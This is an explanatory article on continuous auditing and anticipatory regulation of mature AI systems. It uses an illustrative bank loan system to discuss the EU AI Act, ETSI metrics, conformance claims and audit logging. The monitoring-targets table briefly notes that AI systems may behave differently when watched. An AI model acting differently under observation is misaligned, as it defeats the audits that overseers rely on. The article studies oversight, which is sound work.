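# Continuous Auditing and Anticipatory Regulation of Mature AI Systems

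## What continuous auditing and anticipatory regulation mean

Continuous auditing is the repeated, largely automated checking of a system in use against stated requirements, with results that an independent party can verify. Accountants developed it for financial records, and in 2022 researchers extended it to artificial intelligence. Anticipatory regulation means preparing or adopting rules before anyone has established that a technology does harm, and planning how to gather evidence and revise those rules. The two belong together because regulators who write rules early know little about how the technology will behave in use, and regular audits are one of the few ways to find out.

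Continuous auditing and anticipatory regulation matter most for mature AI systems. A mature system is past its pilot stage, in routine use, and relied on by other people. The term describes how a system is used, not its legal status or quality, so a mature system may be badly built.

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide consumer loan applications (the bank and its figures are illustrative). The system handled 500 applications in its pilot and now handles 40,000 a year. If it reads a monthly income as an annual one in one of every thousand applications, the chance that the pilot contained no such mistake is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61 per cent. A year of routine use should contain about 40. A mature system therefore produces evidence that a pilot of that size cannot, provided somebody looks for it. Some errors stay hidden even then, because an applicant whom the bank wrongly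 refuses never gets the loan, and the bank never learns that she would have repaid it.

The bank's dependence on the system grows over the same period. At half an hour each, 40,000 applications take 20,000 hours, enough work for about twelve full-time loan officers. If the bank has kept three, its fallback (whatever does the work once the AI system is gone) can handle a quarter of the applications. Switching off the mature system would therefore create a queue that lengthens every week and delay loans to people who need the money, whereas switching off the pilot would have caused almost no disruption. Acting on a bad audit finding is much harder at this stage, which is a good reason to want findings early and often.

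### Four kinds of checking

People use several terms loosely for checking an AI system, but the differences in meaning affect who can rely on the result. Evaluation measures what a system does under chosen conditions. For example, the bank's data team runs the system on 5,000 past applications whose outcomes it knows and counts the errors. Monitoring is an operator's own measurement of its system, such as when the same team tracks the daily approval rate and gets a warning if it jumps. An audit compares evidence with a stated requirement and reaches a conclusion meant for someone else. An outside firm might draw 400 recent decisions from the bank's log, ask experienced loan officers to decide the same cases again, and report whether the error rate is under the limit the bank has promised. Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product or system meets the requirements that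 apply to it. For example, before a new credit-scoring system goes on sale, its maker documents how it dealt with risks, data and human oversight, and declares that the system complies.

In practice, the distinction between monitoring and audit is the easiest to lose. The bank's dashboard, however good, becomes audit evidence only when someone else can access the raw log, recompute the figure and confirm that nobody left out the awkward cases.

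### From accounting to AI

Auditors traditionally checked transactions once a month or once a year, after they had gone through. Groomer and Murthy introduced continuous auditing in 1989 to get the information in near-real time, and in 1991 Vasarhelyi and Halper added a monitoring layer for auditors. Two designs have persisted from that period. One uses a module inside the accounting software to test each transaction as it passes, and the other uses a separate layer to read the data from outside. With either design, an invoice paid twice can trigger an alert the same day instead of being found at the end of the year.

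As the software matured, the emphasis in definitions of continuous auditing shifted from the auditor to the electronic system. In 1999 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants defined it as independent auditors giving written assurance through a series of reports, issued at the same time as the events they covered or shortly afterwards. In 2018 Eulerich and Kalinichenko, summing up two decades of definitions, described an electronic support system that tests defined objects against criteria fixed in advance and reports exceptions to the auditor.

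Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki applied the later version to AI in 2022. They defined continuous auditing of AI as a "(nearly) real-time electronic support system for auditors" that automatically and continuously checks an AI system for consistency with relevant norms and standards. They deliberately left out principles, because a machine cannot check a principle until somebody has turned it into a norm or a standard. For example, "treat applicants fairly" has to be turned into something a program can compute, such as a maximum gap in approval rates between two named groups.

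They then scored 35 published frameworks and tools for AI auditing against six criteria, including automation, real-time operation and regular repetition. Seven met five or six of the criteria, and eighteen met two or fewer. Regular repetition was the criterion met least often. So most of what people called AI auditing in 2022 consisted of frameworks and tools for one-time inspections.

Their definition does not require that anyone outside the operator be able to check the results. A tool seen only by the bank's own staff would satisfy it, and the three researchers expected the method to suit internal audit departments best, since it needs constant access to the system. Regulators and customers need more than this, so the definition should also require that an independent party can verify the results. The researchers also recognized that if the auditing software is opaque, someone has to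 audit it too, so they proposed keeping it simple and transparent. This works well for a script that counts errors and compares the total with a limit, but much less well when the checker is itself a large AI model.

### Why one assessment goes out of date

An assessment describes a system as it was on the day of the test. Suppose the bank's system has two parts, a language model that reads payslips and bank statements, and a scoring model that turns the extracted figures into a decision. The supplier of the language model may release a new version that reads some payslips differently. An employee may rewrite the prompt, the standing instruction that tells the language model what to extract. The bank may connect a new tool, such as a different credit bureau's database. It may also open the service to new users, for example brokers, who soon learn how to present an application to get approval.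 Each of these changes can alter decisions, but only the new release of the language model would appear in a record of model versions.

Drift is harder to notice, because nobody at the bank has to do anything. It is change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or results after somebody has assessed it. Suppose the system errs on 1 per cent of salaried applicants and 6 per cent of self-employed ones, and the bank has promised an overall rate below 2 per cent. At the time of the audit one applicant in ten was self-employed:

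$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 6\% = 1.5\%$$

Two years later, after layoffs in the region, it is three in ten:

$$0.7 \times 1\% + 0.3 \times 6\% = 2.5\%$$

The bank now breaks its promise even though the system has not changed since it passed the audit. An auditor who reran the original test cases would get 1.5 per cent again and miss the problem, so continuous auditing has to use current cases. A material change is one large enough that people can no longer rely on an earlier audit conclusion. In this example, that change happened in the labour market.

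### Rules before and after harm

Rules also become outdated, and regulators can write them at different times. Reactive rule-making means writing or changing rules after harm has occurred or someone has shown it. The rule-maker then has real cases to work from, but the people in those cases have already been harmed.

Anticipatory regulation means preparing or adopting rules before harm is established, with planned ways to gather evidence and revise them. Acting early can prevent harm, but the rules rest partly on forecasts, so they need to include a plan for revision.

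Geoff Mulgan, then head of the British innovation foundation Nesta, said in the Innovation Growth Lab's *Anticipatory regulation* (2017) that regulators had long assumed they could ignore a new development until it reached a certain scale. That was tolerable while companies grew slowly. Once a small firm could become very large within a few years, regulators might not examine a product until millions of people already depended on it.

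Nesta's *Renewing Regulation*, published in 2019, turned the idea into six principles. Regulators should involve the public and other outside groups, prepare for several possible futures, engage with innovators early, revise as they go, judge companies by outcomes, and run experiments. The fourth principle, "test-and-evolve rather than solve-and-leave", best distinguishes the approach from ordinary early legislation. A legislature that bans a technology in advance and never revisits the ban has acted early, but it has not practised anticipatory regulation. Nesta also said that the principles imply neither more regulation nor less, and admitted that there was little robust evidence on which regulatory practices work.

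In a successor paper from the same organisation six years later, Mealings, Torres Alam and Dyson (2025) were more guarded. They reported the complaint that outcome-based rules had increased flexibility but reduced certainty, so that firms found it too risky to act on them. They also conceded that wider consultation can cause delays. Whether acting early is worth these drawbacks depends a good deal on the harm in question.

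### The EU AI Act, as far as it matters here

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the most developed example of rules that apply across sectors. It sorts AI systems into four classes, which the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) lists as unacceptable risk, high risk, transparency risk, and minimal to no risk. The Act bans unacceptable-risk practices and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems. For transparency-risk systems, it requires disclosure, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine.

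A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product that other EU laws regulate, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one; Annex I lists these laws. Or it may serve one of the uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas including employment, education and policing. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, an unofficial copy, point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud, so the bank's loan system is high-risk.

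Duties fall on different parties. The European Commission's *Article 3*, part of its online edition of the Act, defines a provider as a party that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. It defines a deployer as a party that uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. If the bank bought its loan system, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that built the system for its own use is both. Providers must run "post-market monitoring", which means collecting and reviewing experience from use to spot any need for correction. This monitoring becomes audit evidence only if someone other than the provider can check it.

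The dates changed in the summer of 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) entered into force on 27 July, six days before the requirements for systems like the bank's would have started to apply. Together with the earlier stages in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, it gives this calendar:

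| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models; governance bodies |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
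| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems under Annex III, including credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems under Annex I |

The Act mixes reactive and anticipatory rules. The bans of December 2026 are reactive, because legislators justified them by the spread of tools that people were already using to abuse others. The high-risk requirements are closer to anticipatory regulation, because they cover a kind of use whether or not anyone has shown that a particular system did harm, and because yearly reviews of the list of high-risk uses began before the requirements applied.

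For mature systems, an exemption matters more than the compliance dates. Under the European Union's amended text, a high-risk system already on the market or in service before the relevant date comes under the high-risk requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the bank's system is running on 1 December 2027 and its design does not change, the requirements do not apply to it, although banking and data-protection law still do. Drift like that in the example above does not seem to count as a design change, since only the applicants changed. The new requirements may therefore apply last to the systems with the most users and the longest histories.

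### How audits and rules depend on each other

Anyone revising a list of high-risk uses needs to know which uses go wrong, and how often. The European Commission has to review the Act's lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices every year, and its first review, in May 2026, gives a fair idea of how this works without audits. Commission staff examined 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 in a database that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, compiles mostly from news coverage. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU law. About 30 per cent deserved a closer look, but some of those could not be classified because their summaries were too short. Member states told the Commission that they had little concrete data to justify changing the list of prohibitions, which is unsurprising because enforcement had not yet begun.

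News reports also don't show how common errors are. Ten stories about loans a bank wrongly refused might come from a system that decides a thousand applications or from one that decides ten million. An audit that samples decisions produces an error rate that a regulator can compare between banks and between years.

Rules, in turn, determine what auditors examine. Annex III excludes fraud detection, so the bank's fraud filter is exempt from the high-risk requirements even though it can block the same person's loan. Respondents to a 2025 consultation pointed out that the credit entry also does not clearly cover tenant screening or the checks that telecoms and utility companies run on new customers. The European Commission committed to monitoring this area and collecting data on actual harms.

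To add a use to the list, the Commission must show that it poses a risk at least equal to that of the uses already listed, but the records and checks that would best demonstrate this risk are mostly required only for listed uses. Evidence about unlisted uses therefore has to come from court cases, journalism, audits that companies commission voluntarily, or regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised schemes in which firms test a product under agreed conditions while the regulator learns from it.

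## Turning a legal duty into a claim that can be tested

An audit needs a precise requirement, and laws seldom provide one. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number. An auditor who finds that the bank's loan system gets 3 per cent of applications wrong cannot tell from the Act whether the bank has complied. Somebody first has to decide what counts as an error, what error rate is acceptable, and which version of the system the result covers. Whoever makes those decisions has a large influence on whether the system passes.

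### From duty to metric

The main detailed procedure is ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), a technical specification from one of the three standards bodies that the European Union officially recognises. ETSI (2026) announced it as support for the Act's post-market monitoring duties, but the Act does not require anyone to use it. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, a short account by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, divides the method into two phases. People first set up the measurements, which includes turning duties into metrics, and software then repeats the measurements.

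The bank would first list, in one document, the duties that the AI Act, data-protection law, anti-discrimination law and its own lending policy impose on the loan system. Where two sources conflict, binding law prevails over harmonised standards (standards written at the European Commission's request to spell out a law), which in turn prevail over industry practice and internal policy. For example, if the lending policy favours certain postcodes and the effect is unlawful discrimination, anti-discrimination law overrides the policy.

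The bank then groups the duties under broad headings, which must include accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and avoidance of unwanted bias, and lists the risks under each. Each risk needs a requirement or some other remedy, each requirement needs a metric with a unit, and each metric needs a documented method of measurement. ETSI also wants a stated frequency for each check and a justification for each pass mark. A risk drops out of the assessment only if the organisation decides to accept it. This gives the organisation considerable power, because nobody will then measure that risk.

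Each system also needs a named owner with authority to spend money and to accept or reduce risks. At the bank this should be the head of consumer lending rather than a data scientist, who can report a bad number but cannot hire loan officers or stop the system.

For the duty to be accurate, the chain might look like this (the details are illustrative):

| Step | Loan system |
|---|---|
| Duty | Decisions must be accurate |
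| Risk | The system misreads an income and refuses a sound application |
| Requirement | Decisions follow the lending policy, applied to correct figures |
| Metric | Percentage of decisions that do not |
| Threshold | Below 5 per cent |
| Measurement | Loan officers decide a random sample of the same cases again |
| Owner | Head of consumer lending |

The threshold in such a table can be looser than the requirement it is meant to test. In one of ETSI's examples, a company runs an AI assistant that summarises customer support tickets, and the requirement is that no readable personal data appear in its answers or logs. The metric is the share of items in which a scanner detects such data, and the threshold is 0.5 per cent. The scanner finds 0.3 per cent, so the system passes, even though the requirement allows no such data at all.

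ETSI justifies the tolerance by saying that scanners raise false alarms and that the engineering team documented 0.5 per cent as an acceptable risk. A person can check the flagged items to rule out false alarms, but any leaks that remain are real and need a separate justification. The metric also counts only what the scanner detects, so a scanner that misses more leaks produces a better result.

The sample report also omits the number of items scanned. Three detections in 1,000 items and 300 in 100,000 both give a rate of 0.3 per cent, but the smaller scan is weaker evidence. If the true rate were 0.5 per cent, a scan of 1,000 items would still find three or fewer about a quarter of the time. ETSI tells organisations to document uncertainty, but the pass in its example depends only on whether the measured rate is under the limit.

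ETSI's other example concerns drift, and uses the population stability index. This compares the share of cases in each category at two dates:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $q_i$ is the share of category $i$ in the original data and $p_i$ its share now. A retailer's forecasting system must stay at or below 0.20, and it fails with 0.27. The loan system would have failed by the same margin when self-employed applicants rose from 10 to 30 per cent:

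$$0.2 \times \ln\frac{0.3}{0.1} - 0.2 \times \ln\frac{0.7}{0.9} \approx 0.27$$

So the index would have detected a change that rerunning the old test cases missed. But it measures change in the applicants, not in the errors, so it would still be 0.27 if the system handled self-employed people perfectly.

People disagree about which metric to use for fairness. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in American criminal justice to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders at a higher rate than other defendants. The developer used the same data to reply that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score implied the same chance of reoffending in each racial group.

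Both can be right, as an invented loan example shows. Suppose the system refuses everyone it labels high-risk, and we could know who would repay if given a loan. In both groups, 60 per cent of high-risk applicants and 10 per cent of low-risk applicants would default, so each label indicates the same risk of default in either group.

| Out of 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk, refused | 200 | 600 |
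| High-risk, but would repay | 80 | 240 |
| Low-risk, approved | 800 | 400 |
| Low-risk, and would repay | 720 | 360 |
| Share of good payers refused | 80 of 800 = 10% | 240 of 600 = 40% |

The system passes a calibration test but fails a test of equal refusal rates among good payers. More data would not settle whether it complies, because that depends on which kind of equality the law is meant to protect. Under ETSI's procedure, the provider leads the work of translating the legal duty into a metric, and any outside auditor checks or accepts the result. In a self-assessment, the provider accepts its own metric. That may be tolerable for response times, but a provider that chooses the fairness metric after seeing figures like these can pick the one its system passes. A regulator should choose the metric instead, before the results are known.

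### What counts as the system

A failure rate describes the combined performance of every part of the system that produced it. In the loan system, those parts are the language model that reads the documents, its prompt, the scoring model, the credit bureau's database, the rule that sends borderline cases to a person, and the person who reviews them. A reviewer with ten minutes per case will catch mistakes that a reviewer with forty seconds misses, even when the software is the same.

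Several companies may supply these parts, so ETSI lets one assessment draw on another. The bank's audit software could query the language-model supplier's latest results, with each company answering for its own component. This saves work, but the system as a whole can still be faulty when each component has passed its own assessment. For example, the supplier may truthfully report that its model reads 99 per cent of payslips correctly, but have tested it on payslips from another country.

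People also disagree about when a changed system is still the same one. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital that uses an AI system to sort emergency patients by priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds constraints to reduce age disparities, and changes how the system explains its outputs. The hospital's engineers make further changes that the provider does not directly oversee. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists the system is the same. Many clinicians think it is a different one and want a full reassessment. The answer also affects other institutions, because twelve hold licences for the system.

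The Act's test for such cases is "substantial modification", roughly an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Ferrario finds no test in the Act for whether two systems that exist side by side are the same, at least for high-risk systems outside regulated products, such as credit scoring. His example is a vendor that offers two airports nearly identical face-recognition systems and charges far more for the faster one. The authorities consider them the same device because passengers have to queue anyway. The same question would arise if a vendor sold the loan system to a second bank under another name. It would be unclear whether the second bank could rely on the first bank's audit, or would have to withdraw the system if the first bank had to.

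Ferrario proposes to treat two systems as the same if they have the same function, have the same list of requirements for working properly, and meet those requirements to the same overall degree. He would combine accuracy, safety, fairness and the other requirements into one composite level, so that a small drop in one does not force a reassessment. That would spare providers some needless work, but it would also let a gain in accuracy offset a loss in fairness. Ferrario wants providers to declare and justify the weights they use. This makes the trade-off visible, but an applicant from the group treated less fairly may not find it any more acceptable.

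His call for precise statements of purpose is easier to adopt. A stated purpose such as "assesses creditworthiness" is too vague to test. If it is instead "decides online applications from individuals for unsecured loans of up to €25,000, excluding joint applications, with a loan officer available for referrals", an auditor can tell which cases to sample and which uses are out of bounds.

### The conformance claim

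deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, takes a much stricter view of identity, under which any change to the configuration counts as a substantial modification. On that basis the paper defines a conformance claim: a statement that a fixed version of a system fails less often than a set threshold, for a declared mix of cases, until a stated expiry. The central assertion is a weighted average:

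$$\sum_c \hat{q}_c\, p_c < \tau$$

Here $\hat{q}_c$ is the declared share of cases of kind $c$, $p_c$ is the failure rate on that kind, and $\tau$ is the threshold. The full claim has eight elements. The loan system's entries are illustrative, and its threshold and certification level are deVadoss's default values.

| Element | Meaning | Loan system |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration digest | A short code computed from the files that define the version; altering a file alters the code | Code for the models, prompt, tools and settings |
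| Declared mixture | The share of each kind of case | 70% salaried, 30% self-employed |
| Failure threshold | The rate that the system must stay below | 5% |
| Certification level | The highest accepted chance of false certification | 2.5% |
| Monitoring level | The highest accepted chance of a false alarm during use | 5% |
| Horizon | The number of cases after which the claim expires | 20,000 applications, about six months |
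| Fallback | What takes over when the claim lapses | Three loan officers |
| Permitted policies | The ways in which the system may act | Approve, refuse or refer; loans up to €25,000 |

The bank still has to define a failure. It can use the requirement set out earlier and count one failure each time the system's decision differs from the one reached by experienced loan officers. Two officers decide each sampled case independently, from the original documents and without seeing the system's answer, and a third settles any disagreement between them. Defaults would not work as the definition, because a sound lending policy accepts some defaults and refused applicants have no loan to default on. Comparing the system's decisions with the officers' tests whether the system applies the lending policy correctly, but not whether the policy is good.

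It also counts a wrongful refusal and a wrongful approval as equally bad. deVadoss leaves severity out for simplicity and treats adding weights as an easy extension. The bank could also make a separate claim about wrongful refusals, which would be easier to explain to applicants.

With this mixture and the error rates from the drift example, the overall rate is 2.5 per cent, well below the new threshold, but the rate for self-employed people is 6 per cent. At these error rates, self-employed people could make up almost 80 per cent of all applicants before the overall rate reached the threshold. A claim about the average therefore doesn't protect any particular group. If the regulator wants self-employed applicants to have the same protection, it has to require a separate claim for them, and the bank has to check more of their cases.

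The certification level limits the chance of being wrong about the whole system, not about one applicant. If this level is set at 2.5 per cent, a system whose true failure rate is 5 per cent or more has at most a one in forty chance of passing the audit. ETSI's sample report has no such safeguard, and deVadoss similarly complains that the Act's conformity assessment gives no confidence level for its conclusions.

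The main advantage of a digest over a judgment about sameness is that software can compare digests easily. But even correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt voids the claim, and the hospital's month of overnight retraining would have needed about thirty claims. The bank also cannot compute a digest of files it does not hold, so if the language model runs on its supplier's computers, the bank has to trust the supplier's version number. Human reviewers have no digest, but the bank can record their written instructions and the minimum time per case, and treat a change in either as a new configuration.

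When the monitoring raises an alarm, the configuration no longer matches, or the claim expires, the work passes to the three loan officers, who cannot keep up with it. A claim that names them as the fallback should specify which applicants get an answer first and what the 580 or so left over each week will be told.

deVadoss divides these choices between the parties. The bank declares the configuration and the mixture, while the regulator sets an overall certification level for the firm and decides which subgroups need claims of their own. A bank gains by declaring an easy mixture, so somebody has to compare the declaration with real traffic. deVadoss tested the surrounding mechanisms only in simulations, and it remains to be seen how well a working bank could run them.

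### Six kinds of audit target

A failure rate suits some questions much better than others. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the American standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) sorted post-deployment monitoring into six categories after three workshops and a review of 87 papers. Vadlamani and colleagues turned these categories into six kinds of audit. The loan examples below are illustrative.

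| Target | Question | Possible measure for the loan system | Obstacle that Rao and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still work as intended? | Share of wrong decisions | Too few reliable answers to compare with; unsettled baselines |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Share of applications answered within a day | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Do people understand it and work well with it? | Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Little research on how people and systems affect each other |
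| Security | Does it withstand attack and misuse? | Share of forged payslips detected | Systems may behave differently when watched |
| Compliance | Does it follow the rules? | Share of refusals that include the required reasons | Complex and changing rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people? | Access to credit, by district | No settled measures of benefit |

The conformance claim fits functionality, operations and much of compliance well, because each case either fails or does not, and the bank can describe the mix of cases it receives. It does not fit security, because attackers choose their cases. If one forged payslip in a hundred gets through, the forger who finds it will send it again, and the declared mix will no longer match the actual cases. The claim does not fit large-scale impacts either, because no individual case fails. Each refusal in a poor district may follow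 the policy while the district as a whole loses access to credit.

Rao and colleagues found that people working on functionality mostly wondered how to measure, while those working on compliance wondered what to measure. Workshop participants also raised Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes unreliable once people are under pressure to meet it, and the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to find. Both make it tempting to audit the first row of the table thoroughly and treat the result as an audit of the whole system.

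### Duties that resist measurement

Some duties may have no metric. A bank must respect its applicants' dignity, and it can fail to do so while making every decision correctly. For example, a woman applies for a loan, and her income includes a disability benefit. The system asks her four times to prove that she is still disabled, then approves the loan. Her application might count as a success by every measure in the table above.

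ETSI's procedure handles such duties badly. A source can enter the bank's list of duties only if it contains measurable parameters or somebody can derive them from it, and ETSI assumes that people can derive them consistently for any type of AI system. ETSI also requires the list to cover the essential requirements of the relevant law. These two conditions conflict for dignity, and if the bank resolves the conflict by leaving dignity out, the final report will still read "conformant".

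Scheduling human reviews and treating the reviewers' judgments as evidence would be better than inventing a proxy, such as the number of repeated requests for documents. That proxy would catch this woman's case but miss a refusal letter that was truthful and humiliating. Auditors have always used interviews, observation and document review, as ETSI notes in its comparison with traditional audits, and they could do so every month.

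Suppose a loan officer from another branch, a lawyer and a debt adviser from a charity meet monthly. They read the full correspondence in 40 randomly drawn cases, phone ten of the applicants, and write a reasoned finding on each case. Software can check that the meeting took place, that the draw was random and that the bank answered each finding within 30 days. The finding stays in prose, and nobody has to convert it into a dignity score. This arrangement satisfies ETSI's requirement for a stated frequency, but it fits poorly with the requirement for a high degree of automation.

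Goodhart's law applies to panels too, since a panel can produce a perfect record by meeting on time and never finding anything. Giving some of the same files to a second panel would help, because readers would know not to rely on either panel's verdicts if the two often disagreed. Panels also cost money and read few cases. Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring among the field's open questions, and no single formula is likely to settle it for every duty.

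Human review also cannot resolve an objection to a machine making the decision at all. A kinder letter would not satisfy someone who objects to the system's use rather than its performance. Legislators have to decide whether to allow that use before anyone drafts a claim, as they did with the practices that the AI Act bans. If neither a metric nor a panel covers a duty, the bank should at least list it beside the 5 per cent figure, so that nobody takes a passed audit to show that the bank has met it.

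## Collecting evidence and giving auditors access

The bank claims that fewer than 5 per cent of the system's decisions differ from those of experienced loan officers. To check this, an auditor has to examine individual cases, see what the system received and what it did, and be confident that nobody has altered the records since.

### The record of one decision

Suppose a self-employed electrician applies for €12,000 and uploads her tax return and six months of bank statements. The language model takes a figure from the wrong line of the tax return and reports her annual income as €22,800 instead of €34,800. The scoring model gives her 0.41, below the 0.50 cut-off for approval, so the system refuses her.

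If the bank logs only the extracted figures, an auditor will never find this mistake. €22,800 is a plausible income, and the refusal follows correctly from it. The record therefore has to include the documents as they arrived:

| Entry in the record | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Tax return and bank statements, as uploaded | Whether the language model read them correctly |
| Extracted income, with the model's confidence | Where the mistake entered |
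| Credit bureau's reply, as received | What the system knew then, even if the bureau has since corrected its file |
| Score, cut-off and action | Whether the decision follows from the figures |
| Reviewer's changes and time spent, if any | Whether a person caught the error or introduced it |
| Configuration digest | Which version made the decision |
| Time and serial number | Whether any records are missing |

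The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, but it does not specify most of these details for credit scoring. The entry about reviewers is easy to neglect. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, counts a safeguard only if there is evidence that it works. By that rule, the bank could not count human review just because its policy mentions it.

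The software should compute the configuration digest at the moment of the decision and write it into the record, because a version number that an employee types in later shows only what she believed was running. For a language model on a supplier's computers, the bank can send the same ten test documents every day and store the answers. A sudden change in the answers suggests the supplier has altered the model, even if the version number is the same. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest a more developed form of this test in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most advanced models. Auditors would use statistical signatures to confirm that the model they test is the one customers use.

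To detect later alteration, the software can compute a hash of each record, a short code of the same kind as the configuration digest. Including the previous code in each calculation links the records in a chain:

$$h_n = H(r_n, h_{n-1})$$

Here $r_n$ is the new record, $h_{n-1}$ is the code of the record before it, and $H$ is the hash function. Every evening the bank sends the latest code to the auditor. If somebody later changes €22,800 to €34,800, or deletes the electrician's record, the recomputed codes from that point on no longer match the ones the auditor received. The auditor can detect the change without having held any applicant's data before the check.

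A hash protects a record only from the moment the software computes it. If an applicant's income was misread before then, the wrong figure still gets a valid hash. An application that never reached the log has no hash, so to find missing applications, the auditor needs a count from another source, such as the number of decision letters the bank's mail system sent.

Loan officers decide the sampled cases again, and their decisions are treated as the correct answers. In the electrician's case, they find the €34,800 and approve the loan, so the case counts as a failure.

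### Late and missing outcomes

Neither the officers' verdict nor anything in the log can show whether the electrician would have repaid the loan, because she never got it.

Even for approved applicants, repayment data arrive late. If the bank counts a loan as bad when the borrower falls seriously behind within twelve months, the first complete results arrive about six months after the conformance claim expires. By then the bank may be running a different version. Repayment data are still worth collecting, but mainly for checking the lending policy and past versions.

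For refused applicants, waiting does not help. Suppose the bank approves 70 per cent of applicants and 95 per cent of those repay. The share of all applicants who would repay is then

$$0.7 \times 95\% + 0.3 \times r$$

where $r$ is the unknown share of good payers among the people refused. Since $r$ could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, the total could be anything from 66.5 to 96.5 per cent, and a million more approved loans would not narrow that range. The same gap affects fairness. A test of equal refusal rates among good payers, one of the two sides in the COMPAS dispute, depends on a number that the bank's records do not contain.

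Lenders can work around this in a few ways, all imperfect. They can use approved applicants with similar figures to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved. This fails for the electrician because her figures are wrong, so the estimate would compare her with people who really earn €22,800. Lenders can also look up how refused applicants fared with other lenders, but those who found one were probably better risks than those who did not, and they may have borrowed on different terms.

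The most informative method is to approve a few refused applicants at random. Suppose the bank takes the 2,000 refused applicants closest to the cut-off, lends to 200 of them at random, and 170 repay. It can then estimate that about 85 per cent of the 2,000 would have repaid, give or take 5 percentage points. The bank would lose money on the other 30 loans, and those borrowers would have debts they could not pay, so the loans should be small and the regulator should know about the trial. The estimate would not apply to applicants far below the cut-off, whom no responsible lender would include.

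### How long to keep the record

The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, although banks keep theirs under the rules for financial records. Data-protection law, however, forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. Six months is too short to learn whether a borrower defaulted within a year, let alone over a five-year loan.

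A workable compromise is to keep different parts of the record for different periods. The bank could delete the tax return and bank statements once the audit and the time for complaints are over. Until the loan ends, it could keep a reduced record containing the score, the action, the configuration digest, the repayment result and a code in place of the name. If a systematic misreading comes to light three years later, though, nobody will be able to reread the bank's copy of the electrician's tax return. The hash of the deleted document will remain, but it only helps if she still has her own copy to compare.

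### Attempts to build it

*AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) presents a design for continuous AI auditing, based on several rounds of workshops with partners in two projects. In one project, a federal agency used machine learning to extract key facts from environmental permits, and staff corrected the suggestions. The operators wanted to know which kinds of fact the system often got wrong, so the team recorded versions, times, confidence values and staff corrections. In the other, small health companies stored their users' data on a shared platform, and an auditor needed to confirm that the software had checked each user's consent.

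The team drew four requirements from this work: identify the relevant evidence at each stage of a system's life, collect it flexibly from different formats, automate the collection, and make the results easy to query. The first was the hardest to meet with existing tools. Standard machine-learning software already recorded common settings and measures, but somebody still had to decide which questions an auditor would ask, and the teams repeatedly revised their questions. Only part of AuditMAI had been built as a working prototype, and it had not yet been fully evaluated. Its designers also acknowledged that using two cases from their own projects might have biased their conclusions.

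In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) examined what developers record in 85 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, nearly all of which used software libraries for fairness, privacy, explanation or security. They sampled 340 of the 2,937 lines of code that wrote to a log. Of the sampled lines, 249 recorded no measurement, and most of these were general messages for finding bugs. Another 48 recorded training settings, 17 recorded performance and 15 recorded model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The researchers found no logging of fairness, privacy or explanation measures.

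Some developers did calculate such measures. Those on one credit-risk project saved their fairness results to a spreadsheet file instead of a log. An auditor could use such a file only if every run added a dated, versioned copy instead of overwriting the last one. One developer, asked whether his logging supported responsible AI, replied, "In no way, because the top-down commitment is missing." The survey is weak evidence because only 22 of 2,735 people answered. Public projects may also differ from the private systems that banks run. Most of the information the researchers recommend logging describes a model during training. It would help an auditor examine the electrician's refusal much less than the table above would.

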